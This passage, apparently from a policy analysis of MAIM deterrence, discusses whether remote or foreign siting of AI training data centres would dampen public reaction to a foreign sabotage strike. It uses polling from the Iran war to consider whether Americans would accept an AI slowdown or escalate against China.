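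Separating AI training from such services would help. Brookings explains that training can take place almost anywhere, while computers that answer users' questions work better near those users. A remote site that only trained models could therefore stop without cutting off anyone's payments. Companies would lose some flexibility by reserving a site for training, since they would presumably want to use its chips to serve customers between training runs.

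Rogelberg reports that AI infrastructure is especially unpopular among rural Americans, and O'Leary's Utah campus met strong opposition despite its remote location. After an attack, people living near such a site might be the first to blame the company for making their county a target. That could direct some anger away from China, but it would also make the next remote site harder to build.

A site with few people nearby may also seem safer to attack, as drones seemed to Lin-Greenberg's players. Repeated attacks would make a death more likely.

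After the Gulf strikes, UAE officials began considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If replacement centres are built underground, MAIM's advice on remote sites may help only with the first attack.

Building a project far from cities doesn't remove its prestige. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow was inside a mountain, and the Iranian government still had to respond publicly after American bombers hit it. If a president had spent a year calling a desert campus the key to American leadership, few people would think it unimportant just because it was far away.

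The attacks on Amazon suggest that a strike on an American data centre abroad might cause less anger in the United States than one at home. The largest planned site outside the country is a campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease by September 2026. If OpenAI trained leading models there, a rival could attack the project without striking American soil, but it would have to consider how both the American and Emirati governments might respond.

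### Whether Americans would rather back down

Public opinion during the Iran war partly supports Delaney's expectation that the public would rather back down than risk a nuclear war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-March, 66% of Americans wanted to end US involvement quickly, even if that meant not achieving all of the country's goals, and 27% wanted to continue until they were met. Ramsay and Gallagher also note that Trump's approval began falling again in late July, after increased fighting killed several Americans. The deaths did not produce a rally in his support, though other unpopular policies may have contributed to the fall.

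The public would also give a cautious president a reason to delay. In the CNN poll at the start of the war, 62% said Trump should need Congress's approval for further military action. Such a president could ask for a vote and wait for anger to subside, but Congress might demand more than he wanted to do.

But these Americans were judging a war their own government had started. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang's shoot-down experiment suggests that people who dislike distant wars may react differently to an attack on their own side, though the reaction to sabotage that killed no one would probably be milder.

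To back down under MAIM, the United States would have to slow its AI development, as the attacker wanted, as well as refrain from bombing China. Many Americans might welcome a slowdown for their own reasons, as the local bans suggest, but they may not welcome one in the week after China used sabotage to demand it. Quek and Johnston's Chinese respondents disliked that kind of concession, and Americans might too.

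Much would then depend on what the president had said before the attack. If he had already ordered a slowdown for safety reasons, he could continue it and deny that China had changed anything. A slowdown would be much harder to explain if he had promised to win the AI race. State and county bans could also slow new construction without him conceding anything to Beijing, although they would not stop a training run at an existing site.

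Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. American voters might accept a pause that applied to both countries, but they seem unlikely to accept the destruction of a data centre in Nevada while China built a larger one in Guizhou.
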